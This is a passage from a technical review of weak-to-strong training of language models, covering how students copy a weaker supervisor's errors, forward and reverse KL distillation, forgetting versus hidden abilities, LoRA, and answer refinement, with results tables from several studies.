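H(w), the entropy of the supervisor's writing, measures how much that writing varies and doesn't depend on the student. KL(w ‖ s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's. It is zero when the student gives each possible solution the same probability as the supervisor does, and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the student copies the supervisor exactly.

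In the roommates problem, the right first step is to double 10, but the supervisor mistakenly added 5 immediately. Suppose that on problems of this kind the supervisor doubles first 40% of the time and adds immediately the other 60%. At this point in the solution, a student that doubles first 90% of the time has an average loss of 1.42, while one that does so 40% of the time has a loss of 0.67, so training favours the student that makes the mistake more often. If the supervisor always wrote its most probable solution, as in the 2023 chess experiment, every training example would contain the mistake, and a student would imitate the supervisor best by making it every time.

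A strong model has more than enough capacity to copy a small one, but in practice finite training sets and short training protect it from doing so.

### How one false step spoils the rest

When a model writes out a solution, a copied mistake becomes part of the text from which it predicts everything that follows, whereas in classification a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. If a student copies the mistaken setup "John has 10 + 5 =", it will correctly continue with 15 and still get the problem wrong, even if it is better at arithmetic than its supervisor.

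Small losses of reliability at each step also compound over a solution. If a problem needs six steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it solves the problem 83% of the time. At 90% per step, it solves the problem 53% of the time. This assumes the model never recovers from a mistake. A strong model sometimes can, but a supervisor that never corrects itself provides no examples of recovery, and its wrong solutions are examples of continuing after a mistake without fixing it.

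Park and colleagues point to another weakness of training on fixed text. The student learns what to write next only at points that the supervisor's solutions reach. At test time, the student continues its own text, which can lead to points that the training set never covered.

### Signs of copying in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues tracked their student models' accuracy on correct labels during training. Accuracy typically rose throughout when the supervisor and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so ordinary memorization is an unlikely cause of the drop. The researchers concluded that the student was fitting the supervisor's errors.

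To measure how much this lowered performance, they found the training step at which each student did best on correct labels. PGR at that step was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training on the language tasks, and about 5 points higher on judgments of chatbot responses. A real trainer couldn't identify that step without the correct labels. Stopping at the step with the best score on the weak labels recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. The figures are probably a little too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

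Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student agrees with it on 70% of the questions. They found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have shared some of its errors. In a hypothetical test with two possible answers per question, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and they agree on 80% of the questions. The student then repeats 17.5 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes per hundred questions, compared with 7.5 if their mistakes were unrelated.

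Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller pretrained model's errors may be hard for a larger one to fit, at least with limited data. If that held for all kinds of output, the problem would shrink as strong models improved.

Most of this evidence comes from classification, though. Agreement was also high on the written chess moves, but with a given supervisor, larger students had a lower PGR in chess and a higher one in the language tasks. Initial experiments in the same study suggest that students do better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate. A wrong label on an unusual question may be hard to imitate, but a habit of writing solutions that are too short is probably easy to imitate.

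### Taking out the wrong answers

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on several versions of the GSM8K training set. Some contained the weak supervisor's solutions, and others contained solutions that Llama 2 70B had written before training, with four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt. For the two *matched* sets, the researchers kept only questions on which both models had reached the same final answer. These sets therefore had the same questions and final answers, and differed only in which model wrote the solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training.

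| Training set | Gemma 2B as supervisor | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak solutions | 29.04 | 42.38 | 61.33 |
| Weak solutions with correct answers | 46.40 | 54.21 | 67.55 |
| Matched set, written by the supervisor | 42.91 | 53.68 | 65.96 |
| Matched set, written by Llama 2 70B | 59.21 | 61.71 | 65.43 |
| All of Llama 2 70B's own solutions | 58.61 | 59.14 | 62.32 |
| Its own solutions with correct answers | 63.86 | 64.29 | 66.64 |

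Removing Gemma's wrong answers raised the student's score by 17 points, from 29.04% to 46.40%. That is still 10 points below the 56.48% that Llama 2 70B reached with four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt. The 17 points don't measure only the harm from wrong answers, because the filter also cut the training set from 7,000 solutions to probably fewer than 2,000 and left mostly questions that were easy for Gemma.

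The matched sets are a better test. With Gemma as supervisor, 88% of the final answers were correct in both sets. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o check up to 1,000 solutions from each set for errors in the steps. It found no errors in 73.1% of Gemma's solutions and 73.8% of Llama 2 70B's. Yet Llama 2 70B scored 42.91% after training on Gemma's solutions and 59.21% after training on its own. The share of correct solutions explains little of this 16-point difference.

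The results from the unfiltered sets support the same conclusion. When prompted, Llama 2 70B solves little more than half of the test problems, so a large share of the training solutions it wrote must have been wrong. Training on all of them still gave a score 12 points higher than training on only Gemma's correct solutions.

With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, the gap between the matched sets was 8 points, and here Llama 2 70B's solutions had somewhat better steps (76.5% without errors, compared with 72.5%). There was no gap with Mistral 7B. The two larger gaps are well outside sampling error, though each score comes from a single training run.

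On MATH, the matched comparison with Gemma showed no clear effect. Students trained on 448 solutions scored 11.0% with Gemma's text and 11.4% with their own, a difference of two problems out of 500. With so few training solutions and test problems, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Filtering for correct answers did raise the score on MATH, from 10.0% to 15.6%.

### What else the student may be copying

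The student may be learning to skip steps. A solution can be correct but too brief to be a good example. The line "2 × 10 + 5 = 25" correctly solves the roommates problem, so a check for errors would pass it, but a student trained on many such lines learns to combine operations that it would otherwise have written out. Since a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, a shorter solution leaves it less computation before it answers. Shi and colleagues' student that trained only on final answers scored very low, which fits this explanation.

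Skipped steps would also explain why the gap between the matched sets shrank as the supervisors got better, since a better supervisor may write fuller solutions. But Yang and colleagues don't report how long the solutions in each set were, so this explanation is untested.

The format of the solutions, which they also mention as a possible cause, seems unlikely to explain 16 points. All three supervisors had trained on the same reference solutions, and Llama 2 70B had four weak solutions in its prompt to imitate, so the matched sets probably had similar formats.

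Yang and colleagues guess that models learn better from text close to what they would have written themselves. Unfamiliar text changes the student's weights more, and some of those changes may serve only to imitate wording. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) offers some support. Its teacher models had written 16 solutions to each mathematics problem during reinforcement learning, and each student trained on one correct solution per problem. Choosing the solution to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, which also tended to be probable under the student, raised MATH scores by an average of 1.5 points over a random choice. Choosing by the student's own probabilities added about another point, but added nothing in programming.

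That effect is small compared with 16 points. The students were also smaller or weaker than their teachers. All the solutions to a problem came from one teacher, so the solutions probably differed from each other less than Gemma's writing differs from Llama 2 70B's.

Two results from Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text isn't the whole explanation. The ceiling model scored about 72%, more than any student in the table, after training on reference solutions that Llama 2 70B hadn't written either. And the gap disappeared when the supervisor was Mistral, which comes from a different developer. If familiarity were decisive, the best supervisor should have been Llama 2 7B, which belongs to the same family as the student.

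In a second round, the two students trained on the matched sets each wrote new solutions to the training questions. Yang and colleagues again kept the questions on which the answers agreed, and trained on each set. The scores were 45.03% when the first round had used Gemma's text and 60.12% when it had used Llama 2 70B's. A 70B model had now written both sets, but the gap was still 15 points. This suggests that the student had learned a pattern from Gemma's text and reproduced it in its own solutions. The new solutions could still have been improbable under the original Llama 2 70B, so the result doesn't rule out the other explanation.

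### Good solvers whose work is poor training data

For agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, how useful an output is to copy also depends on more than whether it is correct. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected records of four models solving problems in a computer terminal. They gathered about 8,100 successful records from each model, all from the same tasks. They then trained two Qwen3 models on each collection and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks.

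| Model that wrote the records | Its own score | Average turns per record | Qwen3 8B after training | Qwen3 32B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Of the four teachers, the best solver ranked last for the quality of its training data, and the weakest solver ranked first. All four were far stronger than the students, and Qwen3 32B had scored only about 3.5% before training, so training did not do worse than prompting in any of these cases. But the results show that a teacher's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the value of its outputs as training data, even when every example is a successful one.

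Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to visible checking. DeepSeek-V3.2 often looked at a file or folder before changing it, while Claude Opus 4.6 went more directly to the solution. The share of actions that followed a look at the relevant file or folder was 13.4% for DeepSeek and 2.5% for Claude. A 32B student trained on DeepSeek's successful attempts at a set of hard tasks scored 14.6% when those attempts contained more of these checks and 11.8% when they contained fewer. Excluding the relevant checks from the training loss lowered the 32B student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while excluding the same number of other turns lowered it to 19.7%.

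Neither the length of the attempts nor their success accounts for the pattern alone. Among DeepSeek's successful attempts at the same tasks, students trained on the shortest ones did slightly better than students trained on the longest. A 32B student trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek attempts scored 16.1%, about the same as one trained on 8,100 successful attempts by Claude.

This resembles the GSM8K result, in which Llama 2 70B's unfiltered solutions were better training data than Gemma's correct ones. In both cases, the steps the student could copy mattered at least as much as whether the example succeeded. The parallel is limited because a strong solver may leave out steps it doesn't need, whereas Gemma's omissions could also be mistakes.

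### Forward and reverse KL divergence

One proposed remedy for copied errors changes the measure of distance between the student and the supervisor. At a given point in the text, with v running over the possible next tokens, the two versions of the KL divergence are

forward KL = Σ w(v) · log[w(v) / s(v)]

reverse KL = Σ s(v) · log[s(v) / w(v)]

Naive fine-tuning minimizes the forward version, which weights each option by how often the supervisor chooses it. This heavily penalizes a student for giving a low probability to anything the supervisor often writes, including mistakes. The reverse version weights each option by how often the student chooses it, so it penalizes the student for writing things the supervisor rarely writes, but only lightly for leaving out some of what the supervisor does write.

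Here is the first step of the roommates problem again, now with three possible outcomes and a supervisor that is usually right.

| | Doubles first (right) | Adds at once (common mistake) | Anything else | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Confident student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Hedging student | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

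The confident student is right 98% of the time, but its forward KL is almost five times that of the hedging student. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the common mistake, which contributes 0.39 × log(0.39/0.01), or 1.43. The student can reduce this term only by making the mistake more often. The confident student scores better under reverse KL.

Both divergences are still zero only for an exact copy of the supervisor, so with enough training and capacity a student would end up matching the supervisor under either. They differ in which students they count as close to the supervisor and in how hard training pushes the student along the way. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives formulas for the push on each option. With forward KL, the push is the student's probability minus the supervisor's, so training pushes the confident student towards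 the common mistake with a strength of 0.38. With reverse KL, the push is proportional to the student's own probability for the mistake and is only 0.04, so a model that is already confident and right changes much more slowly.

The advantage depends on the supervisor usually being right. If the supervisor made the common mistake 60% of the time and doubled first 39% of the time, a confidently wrong student would have a reverse KL of 0.44, compared with 0.86 for a confidently right one.

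### What reverse KL has achieved so far

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, used both versions to train students to judge which of two chat responses was more helpful or more harmless. With GPT-2 models of different sizes, reverse KL gave the better student in all 12 combinations of models and datasets. With larger Qwen2.5 models, it was ahead in all three pairs, but accuracy was about 95% and the leads of 0.07 to 0.22 points were within sampling error.

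The gains were larger when the researchers deliberately reversed 30% of the weak labels. A GPT-2 Medium student then scored 90.0% under reverse KL and 81.7% under forward KL. With 50% reversed, reverse KL did worse than forward KL, scoring 45.4% compared with 54.0%. Each score comes from a single run, but the results fit the example above, in which reverse KL helps as long as the supervisor's most probable answer is usually right.

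These experiments had only two possible answers and no generated text, so a student couldn't spread its probability over several different mistakes, and there was no chain of steps that one mistake could ruin. Yao and colleagues also prove that, under conditions like those of Charikar and colleagues, a student trained with reverse KL beats its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree. That guarantee, too, is relative to the supervisor, not the prompted strong model.

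Applying reverse KL to written solutions requires the supervisor's probabilities for tokens that the student might choose, not just the supervisor's text. On-policy distillation uses these probabilities on text the student has written, usually with reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues stress that the choice of forward or reverse KL is separate from the choice of who writes the text. They tested all four combinations on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with 8B teachers and 1B students. Students trained with forward KL averaged 71% to 73% whatever the other settings, while those trained with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Forward KL trains the student to cover everything the teacher does, which was less risky here than it would be with a weak supervisor because the teachers were better than the students.

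In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a case where the supervisor really was weaker. The reasoning model R1-Distill-7B scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME before training and about 50% after on-policy distillation from a 1.5B model that scored 51.3%. The drop is only about two problems, since the AIME has 30 a year. The student wrote all of the training text itself, so neither the supervisor's wording nor its finished solutions can have caused the drop.

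Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, warn that training towards a weaker model limits the student to that model's level. In their experiment and in those of Park and colleagues, the students improved because reinforcement learning had made the small supervisors better than the untrained students, but all the students still ended up close to their supervisors' level.

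| Study | Strong model | Test | Before training | Supervisor | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 51.3 | about 50 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Competition mathematics | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen3 8B Base | Logic and number puzzles | 5.0 | 44.7 | 42.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Competition mathematics | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 |

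Park and colleagues report scores averaged over five evaluations during training, and their learning curves level off near the supervisor's score. The student finished within about 2 points of its supervisor, whether it started above it or far below it. The imitation argument implies this result for any objective that is minimized by copying the supervisor. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 45.7%, almost the same as on-policy distillation.

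Park and colleagues also compared their models' writing on 101 features of grammar, punctuation, connecting words and sentence structure. In all five groups of features, the student trained by on-policy distillation wrote more like its small supervisor than like a copy of the same strong model that was trained only on whether its answers were right.

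## Forgetting: lost ability or hidden ability

Copying a supervisor moves the student's performance towards the supervisor's on the training task. Fine-tuning can also make the student worse at tasks that the training data did not target, which researchers call forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks other than the training task.

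A model can forget even when its supervisor is stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned small chat models on answers from a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, after removing the incorrect ones. They also trained the same models with reinforcement learning, which uses each model's own answers. The table shows changes in percentage points. The other tasks included competition mathematics and two tests of safe behaviour.

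| Model | Trained on | Fine-tuning: gain on this task | Fine-tuning: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
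| Qwen2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

As noted earlier, Qwen2.5 7B lost 5 points on GSM8K after training on a 3B model's chat responses. That was forgetting, but the quality of the responses may have had little to do with it, since training on correct answers from a much better model can cause larger losses.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning cut general abilities by 33.2 points on average. Forgetting can also lower the score on the target task, because most tasks need several abilities. The paper gives the example of MathIF, where each question combines a mathematics problem with a rule for the response, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that got better at mathematics but forgot how to follow instructions would still fail. A single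 score therefore can't distinguish forgetting from copying, which is another reason to train a control student on correct text.

### Why another model's text causes forgetting

Tokens that the student finds improbable produce large updates. Training pushes the score of each other possible token down in proportion to its probability, and pushes the score of the token in the training text up by 1 minus its probability. Suppose the token in the text has a probability of 0.01. If the model was unsure and gave 99 other tokens 0.01 each, training pushes the token in the text up by 0.99 and each of the others down by only 0.01. If the model instead gave one other token 0.98, training pushes that token down by 0.98. The loss is 4.6 in both cases, but the second update is about 40% larger overall and works against a single confident prediction, which the model may also need elsewhere.

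Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a confident conflict. For example, the model predicts "ball" but the training text has "truncated icosahedron". They fine-tuned several models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions from a much larger model. GLM4 9B improved from 34.5% to 40.1% on three mathematics tests but fell from 70.2% to 57.3% on MMLU. In a pilot test, leaving out tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks, though the model also learned less of the target task.

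*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that leaving out improbable tokens gives the same gains as training on a model's own outputs. So another model's text may do harm mainly because it contains more improbable tokens. A weak supervisor's text should contain many. In the roommates problem, the student doubles first 98% of the time, so there is a confident conflict whenever the supervisor adds immediately. An unusual but correct phrase could also cause one. Nobody has published a count of such tokens in the weak solutions that Llama 2 70B trained on.

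The other cause is that training never corrects the student on text it would write itself. All tasks share the same weights, so an update that helps predict the supervisor's next word can also change how the student writes code or declines a dangerous request. The loss doesn't measure these changes because it is computed only on the training text.

A result from Chen and colleagues supports this second cause. They fine-tuned models on correct answers that the same models had written before training, and the models still forgot a great deal. When each model instead trained on new answers it wrote at the start of every pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. The earlier answers can't have contained many tokens the model found improbable, so confident conflicts aren't the whole explanation. But once training has changed a model, it would no longer write quite the same answers.

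### Mild and aggressive fine-tuning on GSM8K

How aggressively the model is trained also affects forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) compared two runs that fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B, a very small base model, on GSM8K, and tested for forgetting with TruthfulQA and part of MMLU.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
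| Mild fine-tuning | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| Aggressive fine-tuning | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 |

The "states" in the title each consist of the prompt and the answer so far, from which the model predicts its next token. In fine-tuning, these states come from a fixed dataset, while in reinforcement learning they come from the model's own answers. Nie argues that this difference matters as much as the kind of feedback the model gets.

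Neither fine-tuning run used a weaker model's outputs. To provoke forgetting, Nie set the aggressive run to five passes through the data, a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.0005, and a LoRA rank of 64. The paper doesn't give the mild run's settings, so it isn't clear which change caused the damage.

The drop on GSM8K is also uncertain. All the GSM8K and MMLU scores are multiples of 0.002, which suggests 500 questions per test. If so, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points. The 2.8-point drop on GSM8K could then easily be chance, while the 7.2-point drop on MMLU probably isn't.

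Even so, if harsh training settings can make a model worse without any weak data, as this experiment suggests, they may also explain a drop in performance after training on weak outputs. This is unlikely for Llama 2 70B, because its ceiling model scored high on GSM8K.

Lower learning rates don't always solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short of the same target score, even with more passes through the data. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found a similar trade-off with Llama 3.1 8B. Higher learning rates could improve performance on the new task but substantially reduced earlier abilities.

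### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They trained dozens of models with different settings, mostly versions of Qwen2.5 3B trained on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, averaged over prompts from the new task. In the language models, a curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

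In a toy experiment, the figure was 96%. A small network that could recognize digits and clothing learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Forgetting was the fall in accuracy on clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test cause and effect. Many ways of labelling the digits are fully correct, and they calculated which one keeps the network closest to its original behaviour. A network fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So fine-tuning itself isn't the problem if its targets are close to what the model already does.

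A small example shows why training a model on its own answers keeps it close to its original behaviour. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, both correctly, and otherwise gets it wrong. If it is trained to reproduce only its own correct answers, it will use A 86% of the time and B 14%. The KL divergence from the new behaviour to the old is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. If the training text always uses B, the model becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward leads to the fully correct behaviour closest to the original. Their theorem also uses the divergence from new to old, but the divergence from old to new predicted forgetting slightly better.

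Later studies have found the link less reliable. Chen and colleagues agree that training on a model's own text reduces forgetting, but they found that KL divergence did not always predict the amount of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each comparison included only six models.

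Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation. They trained models that handle images and text on a series of recent and varied tasks, and here reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting too. What matters, they argue, is how far the model has moved on the old tasks, and the distance on the new task reflects this only when the tasks are similar. They prove that

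loss on the old task ≤ B·√(H·D/2)

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the original model's answers to the old task. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. A divergence of 0.01 allows a loss of 100 points, so the bound then guarantees nothing.

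None of these experiments used a weaker model's text. They suggest that such text would cause more forgetting than the student's own, because it leads the student further from its original behaviour, but they don't show how much more.

### Signs that the ability survives

A lower score doesn't show whether training erased an ability or only hid it. If the ability is hidden, the model still has what it needs to do the task but no longer does it by default. The difference matters because a hidden ability may be easy to restore.

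The best evidence from weak supervision is a 2023 experiment in which Burns and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, in this case those just before the output, and leaves the model itself unchanged. If it can predict the right answer, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Averaged over some of the language tasks, the results were:

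- Probe on the untrained strong model, fitted to correct labels: 72%
- Model fine-tuned on weak labels, then a probe fitted to correct labels: 78%
- Model fine-tuned on correct labels: 82%

Fine-tuning on the weak labels, errors included, made the right answers easier to read from the activations and closed 60% of the gap between the first and third results. The correct labels used to train the probe can't explain the improvement, because the probe on the model before fine-tuning was trained on them too. The probe's 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than the student's own accuracy after naive fine-tuning. So the student's activations contained information about the right answer that its output didn't reflect.

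Yao and colleagues later found a related pattern in models saved during pretraining. Students did better under weak supervision when concepts were more linearly readable in their activations.

This is good evidence that knowledge can survive weak supervision in classification, but weaker evidence that it can in written solutions. A probe needs only one yes-or-no signal, whereas a model writing a solution has to choose the right next step many times in a row. A student could have an internal signal that "25" is the right answer to the roommates problem and still have lost the habit of doubling before it adds.

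Even in classification, the evidence is mixed. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students on weak models' judgements about chat responses and tested them on other datasets of the same kind. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. In one case, penalizing changes to the student's activations during training raised its lead over the supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points, which suggests that ordinary training had distorted something useful. But the researchers compared the students with their supervisors and with strong models trained on correct labels, not with the strong model before training, so the results don't show that the students had lost any ability.

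### How training can hide facts

Experiments on factual knowledge give the clearest evidence that a large drop in accuracy can be reversible. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on the other half, where a model that had lost the knowledge should score close to zero. They concluded from the result that most of the knowledge was still there.

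*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) explains how this can happen. The researchers taught a small language model facts about invented people, then trained it only on facts about new people. When the new answers came from a limited set, such as half of the possible cities, recall of old facts outside that set collapsed. Recall partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, even though the old facts never reappeared, and then slowly and permanently declined.

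The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared. Every new example pushed the model towards the same group of answers, and because the questions were alike, this also affected the old ones. The old facts kept their positions relative to each other, so removing the shared shift brought them back. The slow decline came from separate changes that actually erased individual facts.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. After training it on new facts, they removed the single largest component from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. When the new facts shared a useful pattern, such as when the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, further training never undid the shift, but removing the component still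 did.

If nearly all the weak model's solutions are short and start calculating at once, they may also push the student in one shared direction and hide its fuller way of reasoning. If the analogy to Palit and colleagues' work holds, more training on the same solutions wouldn't bring the ability back, because the shared pattern keeps helping the student predict them. This is speculative, since that work studied the recall of facts rather than reasoning and tested only one pretrained model.

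### A theory in which weak supervision preserves abilities

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that seems to contradict the expectation of forgetting. In their theory, weak-to-strong training preserves abilities that standard fine-tuning destroys. The models are two-layer neural networks that score responses, and the correct score is a sum of parts, one for each task:

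r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each task depends on one direction θ in the input x. The strong model has a separate group of neurons for each task. Its pretraining has narrowed down the direction for the target task but not determined it exactly. The weak supervisor has learned only the target task.

In weak-to-strong training, the target neurons learn the target direction and the other neurons' directions barely change, as long as the other tasks have more neurons than the target task or count for less in the total score. In standard fine-tuning, neurons for similar tasks turn towards the target direction before the target neurons have learned it, and so lose their own task. The same pattern appeared in a simulation with two tasks. The second task's neurons stayed almost perfectly aligned with their own direction under weak supervision, but their alignment with the target direction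 rose to about 0.8 under standard fine-tuning.

But the two procedures differ in their inputs and in how they use the labels, as well as in who supplies them. In weak-to-strong training, the inputs come from the strong model's own distribution and lie almost entirely in the part of the space relevant to the target task, and training uses a transformed version of the supervisor's scores. In standard training, the inputs point in all directions and the labels are used directly. The difference in inputs largely explains why the other neurons hardly move in weak-to-strong training. The theory therefore doesn't show that weak labels prevent forgetting, but it fits the finding that a model forgets less when it trains on its own text. Naive fine-tuning on a supervisor's written solutions lacks this protection because the supervisor writes the text.

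The proof also covers only the first layer. Awano and Suzuki point out that training the second layer by the usual method would drive the weights on the other tasks' neurons to zero, because the weak supervisor gives no signal about those tasks. The network would then keep the features but stop using them, which is a simple case of a hidden ability.

### Tests for written answers

Several tests could show whether training on a weaker model's solutions has removed a strong model's ability or only hidden it. Each test needs to compare the trained model with the same model before that training.

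Before training on Gemma's solutions, Llama 2 70B scored 56.48% on GSM8K with four of those solutions in its prompt. Giving the trained student the same prompt would be a quick first test. A score near 56% would mean that training had only hidden the ability. A low score would be harder to interpret, because training might also have made the student less responsive to examples.

Sampling many answers per question can help show whether a student has lost an ability or just rarely uses it. If a student writes a proper solution to a problem only 5% of the time, it will usually fail on one attempt but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50. If, given many attempts at each problem, the student solves nearly as many problems as the untrained model, it can still reason correctly but rarely does so. Lucky guesses would inflate the result, though less for numerical answers than for multiple-choice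 questions with four options.

**Brief retraining on correct solutions.** If training the student on a few dozen correct solutions restored most of the lost 27 points on new questions, that would suggest the ability was hidden rather than lost, because so few examples could hardly teach that much mathematics. Giving Gemma the same training would show how much they can teach a model that never had the ability.

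None of the studies discussed here ran these tests on a student trained on a weaker model's written solutions. Yang and colleagues came closest in their second round, when a student that had trained on Gemma's text trained on its own new solutions and stayed 15 points behind the comparison student. Those solutions were not corrected, so the result shows only that more training of that kind doesn't bring the ability back.

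### What LoRA does and does not prevent

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. The low rank limits the form of the change, but not how strongly it affects the output.

LoRA can help limit forgetting when combined with other measures. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when a large robot-control model learned a series of tasks with reinforcement learning and LoRA. Forgetting appeared when the researchers removed LoRA, and also when they kept it but replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

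Supervised fine-tuning can cause large losses even with LoRA. Llama 2 70B's 27-point loss on GSM8K and the losses in Nie's aggressive run both occurred with LoRA. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B fell from 33.5% to 3.7% on GSM8K after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, while its HellaSwag score barely changed. Palit and colleagues restored facts by removing only one component per matrix. Even the smallest LoRA correction has room for one such component, which may explain why a small correction can do so much.

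Damage from LoRA training is reversible as long as someone keeps the correction separate from the original weights. Removing the correction from Llama 2 70B would restore the original model exactly, but it would also erase whatever the student had learned from the weak solutions. Reducing the correction gradually, for example to half its strength, would show whether the old ability returns before the new learning disappears.

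## Training methods that avoid the loss, and cases where weak outputs help

Several training methods use weak outputs without simply copying them. Most beat naive fine-tuning, but when naive fine-tuning leaves the strong model worse than prompting does, a method can beat it and still be worse than prompting. The student should therefore be compared with the same model before training, given a suitable prompt. Some studies report that comparison, while others report only performance gap recovered (PGR).

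### Letting the strong model rewrite the answers

In refinement, the strong model rewrites the training answers before it trains on them. Somerstep and colleagues use four steps:

1. The weak supervisor answers a set of questions.
2. The researchers pick a few of these questions and answers as examples for a prompt.
3. They put the examples in front of each remaining question, and the untrained strong model writes a new answer.
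4. They fine-tune the strong model on the new answers, without the examples.

The weaker model's text influences the strong model only through the prompt. The strong model can pick up a style or layout from the examples while supplying the facts and calculations itself.

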